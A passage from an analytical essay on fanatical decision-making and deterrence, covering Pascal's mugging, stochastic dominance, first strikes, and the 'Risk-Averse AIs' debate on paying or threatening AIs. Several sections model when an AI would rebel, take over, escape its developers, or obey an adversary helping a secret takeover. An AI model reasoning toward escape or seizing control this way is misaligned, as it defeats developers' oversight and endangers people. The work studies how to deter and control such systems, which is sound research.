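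The agent has almost no way of checking these numbers. With M = 10³⁰, gains larger than 10²⁸ supply 90% of the gain term, although the attack has only about a 10⁻²⁶ chance of bringing such a gain. Losses larger than 10²⁸ supply three quarters of the loss term. Even if the agent could study a million past gains from the first distribution, the largest would typically be around 10¹². The agent would have to assume that the same pattern continued for another 16 orders of magnitude, beyond anything that has ever happened.

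Being fairly confident in one model doesn't let the agent avoid this problem either. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post from the blog Reflective Altruism, describes the reasoning that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, however credible the models that imply low stakes. In the first row of the table, if the agent is 99% sure that the exponent for losses is 0.7 but allows a 1% chance that it is 0.4, the expected loss rises from 2.3 × 10⁹ to about 6.7 × 10¹⁵. That is nearly seven times the expected gain, so the agent refrains because of a model that it thinks is almost certainly wrong.

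Exponents above 1 would keep remote cases from dominating the decision. With a = 2, the expected stake is about 2 even if M is infinite, and stakes above a million contribute only a millionth of it. A strictly fanatical agent could therefore still decide by ordinary harms and benefits if it were certain, or very nearly certain, of such exponents on both sides. Even a small probability of a lower exponent would let remote cases dominate again.

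If both exponents are 1 or less and M is infinite, both expectations are infinite and their difference is undefined. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution of this kind, with no defined expectation, for the value of humanity's future.

### What the agent risks by holding back

Even an agent that is fanatical only about losses will attack if attacking makes the worst losses less likely. The label "Restrained" in the table of utility shapes therefore applies only if refraining is the safer choice.

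*Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that hates red paperclips and faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which 2,000 of them are made. The AI could prevent this by taking over. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, so it would halve the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but it has a 51% chance of being paid enough to make 394 blue paperclips.

These would offset less than a fifth of the damage, but utility falls so steeply in this region that they would make the catastrophe about 51 times less bad. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of the milder one, which together are about as bad as a 9.998% chance of the full catastrophe. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe, which is slightly worse, so the AI cooperates.

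If the AI's confidence in being paid fell from just 51% to 50%, it would rebel, and no finite payment would stop it. The argument also requires that the AI can still spend its pay usefully when the catastrophe happens. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes this as very likely, because the AI could spend the money on its goals in the near term. The condition fails for a state that expects a rival to destroy it, because nothing the state earns by keeping the peace would survive.

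Holding back can also preserve an opportunity. Suppose an agent wants one enormous prize and can try for it only once. If its chance of success is p₁ now and p₂ later, and the probability that it will still be free to act later is r, it waits if r·p₂ > p₁. An agent with a one-in-a-trillion chance today and a one-in-a-billion chance next year would wait even if it were 99% sure someone would shut it down in the meantime.

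This kind of peace needs no threat of punishment, but it lasts only while the agent's prospects are improving. If the deterrer announced a new defence that would cut next year's chance to one in 100 billion, waiting would be worth a tenth as much as attacking today, so the deterrer would do better to install the defence before announcing it.

### First strikes

An attack on a rival's retaliatory forces can change both tails at once. It may make an enormous gain possible, because the rival can no longer resist, and it may remove the threat of an enormous loss. In the invented example below, the gain and the loss each have a size of 10¹², the ordinary downside of attacking is 1,000, and the agent has no chance of the gain unless it attacks.

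| | Rival's forces would survive | Rival's forces would not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the gain if the agent attacks | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance of the loss if it attacks | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance of the loss if it refrains | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Gain term, Δp·G | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Loss term, Δq·L | 900,000 | −90,000 |
| Choice | Refrains | Attacks |

While the rival's forces can survive, the loss term is 90 times the gain term. Once they become vulnerable, attacking is the best protection against being attacked, so the loss term turns negative and both terms favour war. An agent fanatical only about losses would then strike just as readily as one fanatical only about gains, so knowing which kind it faces does not help the deterrer.

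The table holds constant the chance that the rival strikes first, which is a generous assumption. A rival whose forces are vulnerable may fear losing them and strike while it still can. Schelling described how this fear can reinforce itself, with each side more likely to attack because it thinks the other is. A very small suspicion can start this process for an agent with enormous losses at stake.

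### The one percent doctrine

Governments have argued for acting on small chances of disaster. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 briefing about Pakistani scientists who might have been helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that they were, the United States had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

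A reasonable argument supports this. If a nuclear attack on a city would be 1,000 times as bad as a military operation to prevent it, an operation that was sure to work would be worth carrying out whenever the chance of attack was above 0.1%. Accepting that doesn't require fanaticism, since the probability isn't tiny and the loss is finite.

But the doctrine goes further than expected utility, because treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies its weight by 100. If the attack were only ten times as bad as the operation, acting on a 1% chance would do ten times as much harm as it could be expected to prevent, and the doctrine would still require it. The doctrine has no clear implication for a 0.1% chance, whereas a fanatical agent would act on that too if the loss were large enough. The doctrine resembles Schell's demand that people treat the possibility of extinction as though it were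 certain.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), compares the doctrine with strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for action against serious risks even when the evidence is weak. He objects to such rules because precautions create risks of their own. A preventive war might have a 1% chance of causing a nuclear-armed state to collapse and its weapons to reach terrorists. The doctrine would require a government to treat that outcome as a certainty too, so the government would have to both start the war and avoid it.

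Other critics point to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration justified largely by the danger of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. One mistaken war doesn't refute a rule under which 99 out of 100 actions may be mistaken, but it does show how much harm each mistake can do, which the doctrine doesn't take into account. The doctrine also weakens the reason to investigate, because a government that will act the same way at 1% and at 60% doesn't need to know which figure is right.

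The doctrine would make deterrence harder too. A state that couldn't bring suspicion of itself below 1% would expect an attack whether or not it was planning anything, so it would have less reason to hold back.

### How little evidence it takes

A small piece of new evidence may be enough to make a restrained fanatical agent attack. Let G and L both be 10³⁰, with Δp = 10⁻¹² and Δq = 1.1 × 10⁻¹². The loss term exceeds the gain term by 10¹⁷, which seems a huge margin, so the agent refrains. If new evidence then raises Δp by 20%, a change of only two parts in ten trillion, the gain term exceeds the loss term by 10¹⁷ and the agent attacks.

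Evidence that raises a probability by a fifth might well sway an ordinary attacker who is close to indifferent. This case is unusual because ordinary penalties are negligible beside a difference of 10¹⁷, so they can't move the agent away from the threshold. By contrast, if the stakes were capped at 10⁹ and attacking carried a penalty of 10⁶, evidence would have to make the gain about a billion times likelier before the agent attacked.

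Estimates of remote chances also change easily. Years of observation might narrow an estimate of 30% to between 25% and 35%. But an estimate of one in a trillion usually depends on an argument, and finding a flaw in that argument could change the estimate a thousandfold. Other people might not notice what changed it, since it could be a line in a physics paper or an error the agent found in its own reasoning.

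Tarsney points out that realistic choices usually involve small changes to moderate probabilities. A voter's candidate, for example, already has a reasonable chance of winning, and one vote raises it very slightly. A government might similarly believe that it already faces a 10% chance of nuclear war, and that attacking a rival's weapons laboratory would lower this by one part in a billion. If its stakes were large enough, it would attack. An observer who looked only for governments talking about one-in-a-trillion chances would miss this reasoning.

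One stabilising effect is that the agent has a strong reason to find out which tail is larger before doing anything irreversible, because so much depends on the answer. In the example above, information that might reverse the decision is worth far more than what the agent would ordinarily lose by delaying. An agent that expects to learn more and still be able to attack later would therefore study the question first. But it would have to weigh this against everything it risks by waiting, and the research might lead it to attack.

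### Whether background uncertainty restores ordinary judgment

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes that agents rely only on stochastic dominance, which compares options by their odds of reaching each level of value. An agent may choose any option that no alternative dominates. This offers agents a way to avoid letting remote possibilities determine their choices, without giving up ordinary judgments about risk.

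On its own, this rule permits almost anything. It doesn't even require an agent to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. Tarsney's main idea is that the rule becomes much stricter once the agent considers background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about value that its choice doesn't affect. In his example, somebody choosing a retirement fund cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on her other assets. Somebody who cares about the total value in the world has far greater background uncertainty, because nobody knows how much value the world already contains.

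Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere and has only a rough idea of how many there are already. It can give up c paperclips for a probability p of gaining G. Without background uncertainty, refraining guarantees that the AI does no worse than now, so taking the gamble doesn't dominate. If the background uncertainty is wide enough, refraining no longer guarantees any particular total. Giving up c makes the AI slightly less likely to reach any given total, but the chance of gaining G makes it more likely to, and the second effect may be larger for every total.

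The calculation is exact if the background follows a Laplace distribution, whose probabilities fall exponentially on both sides of its centre. Tarsney uses this family as his benchmark, since his results apply best to backgrounds whose tails are at least as heavy. If ρ measures how widely the background is spread, paying dominates refraining when

**p ≥ (1 − e^(−c/ρ)) / (1 − e^(−G/ρ))**

The table gives this threshold for c = 1 and ρ = 10⁶, next to the chance at which the expected gain would equal the cost.

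| Size of the gain, G | Chance at which paying dominates | Chance at which p·G = c |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | About 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁶ | About 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁹ | About 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10³⁰ | About 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ |

When the gain is much smaller than the background spread, stochastic dominance requires almost exactly what maximising expected value would. For much larger gains, the threshold stops falling at about c/ρ, however large the gain becomes. Tarsney proves two general theorems that support the same pattern. With enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value comes to dominate, but this takes far more uncertainty when its advantage depends on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs.

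This helps a deterrer in one respect. Tarsney's rule would allow, but not require, an agent to turn down a one-in-a-trillion chance of conquering the universe and base its decision on the ordinary losses of war.

However, the rule also limits how cautious an agent may be. The formula gives the same threshold as for a CARA agent with α = 1/ρ. If ρ is 10⁶, an agent that would otherwise refuse low-probability gambles must give up one unit for a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion. Background uncertainty can therefore push a cautious agent towards attacking.

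That seems to conflict with the claim in *Risk-Averse AIs* that a CARA agent makes the same choices whatever independent background risk it faces. The claim holds as long as the agent's expected utility is finite. With a Laplace background and no floor on w, this requires ρ to be less than 1/α, which is only 100 when α is 0.01. With a wider background, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the CARA formula can't rank them. An agent that still accepted stochastic dominance would then have to follow the thresholds in the table.

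The rule is also less helpful when an attack could bring either an enormous gain or an enormous loss. If the gain G and the loss L are both far larger than the spread of a Laplace background, attacking makes both the highest and the lowest totals more likely, so neither option dominates. The agent may decide by the attack's ordinary disadvantages, by hope of the gain or by fear of the loss, and all three are rational by Tarsney's standard. A deterrer that knew the agent followed this rule still couldn't predict whether it would attack.

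Tarsney's proposal is also controversial. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to say that neither of two options is rationally better whenever neither dominates the other, and prefers to keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. On that view, an agent with finite stakes still maximises expected value, so the tails of the distribution still determine its choices.

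The argument is also harder to apply to conquest. Background value must be independent of what the agent chooses, so the larger the prize, the less value is left to serve as background. A state fighting over a province leaves most of the world's value untouched, so an agent that cares about all of that value has a wide background against which to judge the war. An AI that might seize everything it cares about has much less.

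## Whether a deterrer can exploit fanaticism

If a large enough threat can sway an agent, however doubtful the threat, that agent ought to be easy to deter. The deterrer would only have to describe a terrible enough outcome and get the agent to give it a tiny probability, and could do without submarines or allies. Pascal's mugging is a good test of this idea, because a small change to the demand turns the mugger into a deterrer.

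### From mugger to deterrer

In Yudkowsky's original version, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars. He threatens that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world, which he claims is a simulation, to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3^^^^3 is so much larger again that multiplying it by almost any probability one could write down leaves a number practically as large.

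Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging", which Hiller and Hasan continue in their own dialogue, replaces the threat with a promise that the mugger makes bigger whenever Pascal refuses. A deterrer may need both threats and promises. An agent already at its lowest possible utility has nothing to fear, but a promise can still tempt it. A threat works on an agent that has little left to gain but dreads some outcome without limit.

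Now let the demand be "do not attack". Let b be the expected benefit of attacking if the agent ignores the threat. As before, q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of the threatened loss L if the agent attacks and if it refrains. The agent holds back if

**(q₁ − q₀)·L > b**

The threat therefore needs three things:

1. Conditional credibility. The agent must think the loss likelier if it attacks than if it refrains, so q₁ must exceed q₀.
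2. A stake the target cares about. L is measured in the target's utility, and a threat to kill people means nothing to an agent that only wants paperclips.
3. No equal threat on the other side. If somebody else threatens a similar loss unless the agent attacks, the two threats offset each other.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about the first of these. One asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, since the mugger might kill the people anyway. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence about a mugger who claims magic powers, but it is enough for a strictly fanatical agent. A deterrer is in a better position than the mugger, because anyone who fears an attack has an obvious motive to punish attackers and leave others alone. The many-muggers argument, that rewards for refusing are as likely as rewards for paying,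 is therefore weaker against a deterrer.

The threat can also backfire. If the agent thinks that attacking now would wreck the deterrer's weapon before anyone could use it, the conditional credibility is negative, and a larger threatened loss strengthens the case for attacking.

Making the demand also lowers the deterrer's credibility, just as asking for a wallet lowers the mugger's, because a deterrer that could punish on a cosmic scale could presumably just stop the attack. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ that the deterrer has such powers, and thinks a deterrer with them would be 100 times less likely to issue this threat than one without them. By Bayes' rule, hearing the threat lowers the probability to about 10⁻²². If the threatened loss is 10⁴⁰ and only attackers would suffer it, the expected loss from attacking is about 10¹⁸, which is 99% lower than it would be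 without this update but still overwhelming.

### Why a larger threat may have no more force

A deterrer that can threaten anything will be tempted to make bigger threats. Whether that helps depends on how quickly the target's belief in the threat falls as the threat grows. In the table, q is the threat's conditional credibility and q·L is its force.

| How q falls as L grows | Force of the threat, q·L | Effect of a larger threat |
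|---|---|---|
| It stays above some fixed minimum | Grows at least in proportion to L in the long run | Stronger without limit |
| In proportion to 1/√L | Grows in proportion to √L | Stronger, but slowly |
| In proportion to 1/L | Constant | None |
| In proportion to 1/L² | Shrinks in proportion to 1/L | Weaker |

Pascal tries the third kind of belief in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue. He refuses to give one probability that would cover every promise the mugger might make, because the mugger could then name a reward big enough to beat it. Instead he gives a function. The probability that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is

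**1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))**

The chance of receiving one promised day of bliss is about one in a billion. A promise of a million days is worth slightly less than a millionth of a day in expectation, and no promise is worth more than that. If a target's beliefs followed the same pattern, a deterrer could prevent only attacks that the target hardly cared about, no matter what the deterrer threatened.

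The mugger gets around this by adding more muggers. Pascal doesn't yet know how many days he will be offered, so he guesses that the chance of an offer of x days is 1/2ˣ, which makes the expected value of the deal about two billionths of a day. The mugger's boss then tells him that if the mugger offers x days, another 2ˣ people will silently promise him the same, each as believable as the mugger. The 2ˣ promisers cancel the 1/2ˣ chance of the offer, so the expected value becomes the sum of x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) over every possible x. The terms rise towards a millionth, so the sum is infinite. Pascal thinks the boss's story has a chance of only one in 1,000 quadrillion, but the expected value is still infinite when multiplied by that chance.

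Pascal answers with a steeper function, replacing x with 2ˣ, and the deal becomes almost worthless again. The mugger complains that this is ad hoc. Pascal was content with his first function until it gave an answer he disliked, and he admits that he has no independent idea of what the right function looks like. Pascal could refuse to give any function, but then he would need a reason for giving probabilities about anything else.

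The complaint is only partly fair. Pascal originally thought that bigger promises are less believable, and 2ˣ people who each promise x days are together promising x·2ˣ days. If he had applied his first function to that total, no offer could have been worth more than a millionth of a day, and the boss's trick would have failed. His mistake was to judge each promiser separately, as if the other promises had no bearing on that person's credibility. Using the first function consistently leads to a function at least as steep as the second.

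This doesn't explain why belief should fall in proportion to the size of a threat. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its probability. Adding an arrow to 3^^^^3 takes little extra description. If it took 20 bits, the probability would fall by a factor of about a million, while the number of victims would grow by a factor that ordinary notation can't express. For such an agent, a larger threat is almost always a stronger one, unless the agent's expected utilities are undefined, as de Blanc's results suggest they may be.

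Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation. He called this a hack and doubted that it was true, since it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason to doubt such threats. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 3^^^^3 others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should think it correspondingly unlikely that they are. This works quite well for threats against people but is harder to apply to a threat about paperclips, because a paperclip could never have been in the agent's position.

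Most deterrers will have to guess what their target believes. In the invented figures below, the attack is worth 50,000 to the target.

| Threat | Loss, L | Conditional credibility | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the attacker's bases | 10⁴ | 50% | 5,000 |
| Starting a general war | 10⁷ | 1% | 100,000 |
| Punishment on a cosmic scale | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00001 |

Only the threat of general war prevents the attack. If the target instead gave the cosmic threat a probability of 10⁻³⁰, that threat's force would be 10 billion and nothing else would matter. The deterrer can't easily find out which probability the target assigns, because the target's everyday choices look the same either way, so a threat that the deterrer can visibly carry out is a safer choice.

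### The red-paperclip exchange

The most detailed argument about threats of this kind took place online in 2026, after the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill published *Risk-Averse AIs* with Forethought. The paper addresses the concern that if developers can steer an AI with modest payments, outsiders could too. It argues that an AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how big it is. If the AI sees a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394 and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay, it stays with the developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

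Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked what would happen if the outsider made a threat instead, and Thornley replied for the report's side. In Dai's first case, the AI wants resources for their own sake, and its utility can't fall below the level it has with none. A foreign adversary threatens to strike the AI's data centres and leave it with nothing unless it helps them take over the world in secret.

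Thornley answered that the developers can make the same threat more credibly. They watch the AI closely, control its salary, have committed to stopping that salary after misbehaviour and have a record of keeping such commitments. The developers might even have sent the message as a test. A real adversary would see less of what the AI did, so it might strike an AI that had obeyed or spare one that had not. This is a good answer because the AI has a utility floor. Nobody can threaten it with anything worse than zero resources, so it has more reason to heed the more credible threat.

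Dai's other case removes the floor by using the AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. The adversary threatens to make red paperclips, launch them into space and then destroy the Earth so that nobody can ever make blue ones. Thornley modelled the AI as trying to minimise the chance of an "unmitigated" catastrophe, one that its pay has not allowed it to soften by making some blue paperclips. Such a catastrophe requires both that the adversary carries out the threat and that the mitigation fails. The AI therefore gives in only if

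**P(mitigation fails if it gives in) / P(mitigation fails if it refuses) < P(execution if it refuses) / P(execution if it gives in)**

Thornley calls the left side the developers' ratio and the right side the adversary's ratio. The developers' ratio measures how strongly the chance that mitigation fails depends on the AI's behaviour, and the adversary's ratio measures the same for the chance that the threat is carried out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the adversary carries out the threat if the AI refuses and a 5% chance if it gives in, so the adversary's ratio is 2. If mitigation fails 60% of the time when the AI gives in and 20% of the time when it refuses, the developers' ratio is 3. Giving in then leaves a 3% chance of unmitigated catastrophe and refusing leaves a 2% chance, so the AI refuses.

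Dai replied that nothing could mitigate a million red paperclips followed by the end of the Earth. Mitigation would fail whatever the AI did, so the developers' ratio would be about 1 and the adversary would need a ratio only slightly higher. Even a barely credible threat could be enough. If the AI thought the adversary had a two in a trillion chance of carrying out the threat if it refused and a one in a trillion chance if it obeyed, the adversary's ratio would be 2 and the AI would give in. Dai thought the developers would have to make the same threat to match this, and he presumed that none would find that acceptable.

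Dai is right that the adversary needs very little credibility. For the AI in *Risk-Averse AIs*, with risk aversion set at 0.01 per paperclip, a million red paperclips would lower its utility by about 10⁴³⁴³ units, while no amount of pay could raise its utility more than one unit above the level at zero. A one-in-a-trillion difference in the chance of such a loss would therefore outweigh any salary. Thornley accepted the point about the developers' ratio and proposed ways to raise that ratio.

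One was a standing policy of giving the AI an extra reward for credible evidence that somebody was threatening it. This is more effective than Dai allows. With this utility function, 1,000 additional blue paperclips make any catastrophe about 22,000 times less bad, whether it involves 2,000 red paperclips or a million. The AI would have to make the blue paperclips before the adversary destroyed the Earth, and in a way that the destruction couldn't undo. If the AI thought it had a 90% chance of doing this after reporting the threat, and no chance after giving in, the developers' ratio would be about 10. The adversary would have to make itself about ten times as likely to carry out the threat if the AI refused as if it obeyed.

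Thornley also suggested that developers could threaten to make a small number of red paperclips if they caught the AI working for an adversary. The worst outcome would then be for both parties to carry out their threats. Adding 2,000 red paperclips to the adversary's million makes the result about 485 million times worse, so the AI would mainly try to avoid that combination. If the developers would catch and punish half of the AIs that gave in, but wrongly punish only one in 1,000 of those that refused, their threat would outweigh the adversary's as long as the adversary was less than about 500 times as likely to carry out its threat when an AI refused as when it gave in. The developers' threat would work only if they could carry it out before the Earth was destroyed.

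His last suggestion was to send the AI many fake threats and, if it obeyed one, to make red paperclips with some tiny probability. This is less convincing because a punishment of 2,000 red paperclips is negligible beside a million. The developers would have to be ready to make a comparable number, though the probability of their doing so could still be very low.

Thornley's practical argument is stronger than Dai's if developers set up these protections in advance, because they can usually observe the AI more closely than an outsider can. Obeying the adversary would also give power to people willing to make red paperclips, which might raise the chance of execution. But Dai's example succeeds if developers have prepared nothing. It would also succeed if an adversary stole the AI and ran it on the adversary's own machines, because the adversary, rather than the developers, could then see everything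 the AI did.

### Threats from a third party

A third party could make the agent attack with the same kind of threat that a deterrer uses to prevent an attack. Suppose a deterrer threatens the agent with a loss of 10³⁰ if it attacks, with a conditional credibility of 10⁻¹⁰. A third party threatens a loss of 10⁵⁰ if it does *not* attack, with a conditional credibility of 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying loss by credibility gives the deterrer's threat a force of 10²⁰ and the third party's a force of 10³⁰. The agent therefore attacks, even though the deterrer's threat is 10 billion times more credible, because the third party threatens a much larger loss.

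The deterrer could respond with a bigger number, and so could the third party, and the contest would continue until something stopped larger threats from carrying more weight. If the agent's belief in each threat falls in proportion to the threat's size, the more trusted party wins. A limit on the agent's utility has much the same effect, as in the example of the AI that turns down the universe. Thornley makes the converse point that an adversary with extremely low credibility could manipulate an AI that isn't risk-averse by promising it enough. A deterrer with a good reputation would therefore usually prefer its target *not* to be fanatical, since fanaticism wastes the advantage of that reputation.

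This matters for proposals to build such a weakness into an AI. In a 2020 paper on his Achilles heel hypothesis, the computer scientist Stephen Casper argues that even a superintelligent system might have stable flaws in its decision theory that lead it to choose badly against an adversary. He also considers how people might implant such flaws. A developer might see susceptibility to improbable threats as a last resort for controlling an escaped AI. But the developer would have to keep the susceptibility secret, and anyone who discovered it, including another AI, could use it just as well. Thornley mentions secrecy as a defence in the red-paperclip case, since an adversary must know what the AI hates before threatening to make it.

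### Targets that prepare for threats

A fanatical agent can expect people to threaten it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that anyone can control an agent that takes every remote threat seriously by making a few unfounded claims about big numbers, and that once people learn this, the agent will have no acceptable outcomes left. This is an argument for a policy of refusing threats, even if giving in looks better each time.

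Foresight alone does not protect an agent with unbounded utility from exploitation. Suppose a mugger tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes n tosses, threatens the agent with a loss of 2ⁿ units. The agent thinks the mugger has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out any such threat. Before the tosses, each possible n adds a millionth of a unit to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. After the tosses, the agent knows n and the expected loss is finite. It will therefore pay any finite fee to stop the mugger from starting again with a new threat, whatever n is. The agent knows this before the first set of tosses, even though at that point it considers the two sets equally bad.

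Russell argues in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that fanaticism conflicts with reflection principles, which forbid this sort of pattern. Roughly, if an agent is sure it will prefer an option once it has learned more, it should prefer that option now. The agent in the example can foresee the fee and will still pay it. A deterrer could obtain restraint instead of a fee by promising to toss again after any attack.

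The agent might respond by changing what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that at first cares only about paperclips but later comes to value people too. It realises that a group could force concessions from it by threatening to kill many people or destroy many paperclips. So it gives itself an enormous disutility from ever giving in to blackmail, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know.

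An agent normally has reason to protect its goals, because almost any change to them makes things worse by its present standards. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most exceptions. The agent must expect to do better by its *old* utility function after the change, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. An AI that has quickly become the most powerful agent in the world has little reason to change its goals, since it has little to fear from anyone.

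The condition about observation is hard to meet. A blackmailer who doesn't believe in the change will make the threat anyway, and may carry it out. In the story, the AI worries that its past self might have installed a hidden mechanism to restore its old goals, and uses a lot of computing power to look for one. An outsider could hardly be more certain than the AI that no such mechanism exists.

These failures could decide whether a fanatical agent commits itself to refusing, because it will do so only if that lowers the total chance of the enormous loss. Suppose that an agent known to give in attracts 1,000 threats, and each has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of leading to that loss even though the agent obeys, making about 10⁻¹² in total. An agent known to refuse attracts only one threat, from someone who doesn't know that it refuses, with a 10⁻¹³ chance of being carried out. Refusing is then ten times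 safer. But if that person would carry out the threat with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, giving in is ten times safer, and what the agent loses by obeying 1,000 muggers is trivial by comparison.

The deterrer can use self-modification too. Miller and colleagues quote Steve Omohundro, a researcher on the motives of advanced AI, who says an agent might change its utility function so that it wants revenge even when revenge harms it, and reveal this to an opponent. The opponent would then have reason to believe a threat that it would otherwise dismiss. But an agent that can rewrite itself has less need of a good reputation, because after breaking its word it can win back trust by changing its utility function again. Others will therefore rely less on its fear of losing their trust. If the deterrer makes itself certain to punish and the target makes itself certain to ignore threats, each has removed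 the other's reason to back down, and the enormous loss may happen.

Tobias Baumann, who writes about risks of astronomical suffering, has proposed a less confrontational change called a surrogate goal. The agent gives itself a new aversion to something harmless, such as platinum spheres of one exact size, and makes threats involving the spheres at least as effective as threats against its original goals. Blackmailers should then threaten to make spheres, which also takes fewer resources. If a blackmailer carries out the threat, the spheres are no loss by the agent's original standards.

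Unlike a commitment to refuse, a surrogate goal leaves the agent open to deterrence. A deterrer could welcome this, because it could threaten to make spheres instead of preparing a real catastrophe. This works only if the agent's new aversion to spheres is genuine. If the agent attacks because it secretly regards the spheres as harmless, a deterrer that notices will go back to threatening what the agent really cares about.

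The target could also try to escape the deterrer. Dai argued that developers who can reduce an AI's wealth to zero are a permanent danger to it, since they might do so by accident or because of political change. Over time, that danger could add up to more than the one-off risk of trying to escape. He compared the AI to a scientist forced to work by someone who holds an object of great sentimental value to the scientist and threatens to destroy it.

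Thornley answered that the AI in *Risk-Averse AIs* behaves almost as if it were short-sighted. At any moment it mainly wants its next $400, which takes 40 days to earn at $10 a day. If the developers had a 1% chance of ruining it each year, the chance in those 40 days would be about 0.1%, and an escape attempt would probably be riskier. This argument holds for an AI that can't end up with less than zero. For an agent that could suffer an enormous loss at any future date, the same 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. That agent would have a strong reason to remove the danger, so a threat meant to deter it could lead it to attack.

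### The cost of making the threat real

A deterrer that relies entirely on the target's imagination controls neither q₁ nor q₀. To raise one without the other, it has to show that it can do the harm and that it would do it only after an attack. Deterrence with ordinary weapons already requires this, but when the stake is large enough to interest a fanatical agent, the deterrer has to prepare something that nobody should ever want to use.

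Such a device might go off by accident. Suppose it would kill all eight billion people on Earth, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that a fault or false alarm triggers it. That is 8,000 expected deaths a year, or about 400,000 over 50 years. The danger also weakens the threat, because the device might go off even if the target doesn't attack. If the target thinks the device is equally likely to go off whether or not the target attacks, the conditional credibility is zero, however reliable the explosives are. Thieves or a later government might also use the device to make the opposite demand.

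Since a tiny risk can be enough to restrain a fanatical target, the deterrer could replace certain retaliation with a lottery that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of setting off the device after an attack. The lottery would then cause less than a hundredth of a death in expectation. Almost all of the danger would come from having built the device, because it could still go off by accident.

The moral objection depends on what the deterrer threatens. Making red paperclips hurts nobody except an AI that hates them, but Thornley was unsure whether developers would accept even small or very unlikely threats to make some. *Risk-Averse AIs* takes seriously the possibility that an AI's interests matter morally. If they do, deliberately bringing about what the AI dreads most could wrong it. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to create people in order to kill them, and Dai's adversary threatens everyone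 on Earth. Kavka's puzzle about intending to do what would be wrong applies fully to these threats, whose victims have no part in the dispute.

If a deterrer cares about the people its threat would kill, and maximises expected utility without limits, it can't treat a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ deaths as decisive for its target but negligible for itself. A threat to make red paperclips or platinum spheres avoids this problem, because the loss is enormous only to the target.

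## Whether an agent can be freed of fanaticism, and what that does to deterrence

Fanaticism makes an agent hard to deter and vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, so the agent or its designers might want to remove its fanaticism. But an agent that thinks carefully about its own preferences may decide to stay fanatical, because the alternatives also have strange consequences.

### A chain of sensible trades

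In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with 99.9% probability. She accepts, since the extra risk is so small. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so she will almost certainly die that night.

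The argument for fanaticism has the same structure:

1. Whatever the prize and its probability, some much larger prize at 99.9% of that probability is better.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This is transitivity.
3. Enough steps of this kind bring the probability below any level one cares to name. So for any sure good and any tiny chance, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

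Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises, so Beckstead and Thomas present the problem as a trilemma. An agent can be reckless, their word for fanatical. It can be timid, and at some point turn down an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid a slightly higher risk of getting nothing. Or it can have non-transitive preferences, liking every swap but preferring the first ticket to the last. In that case, somebody could repeatedly trade it through all the tickets and back to the first, charging a small fee for each swap.

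Timidity is the most useful of the three to a deterrer. For example, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 has a utility that never exceeds 1. Once it is sure of about $691, it will not accept a 0.1% chance of ending up with nothing, however large the prize. That preference would be odd in a person, but it means that a small risk of losing everything is enough to deter the agent from stealing.

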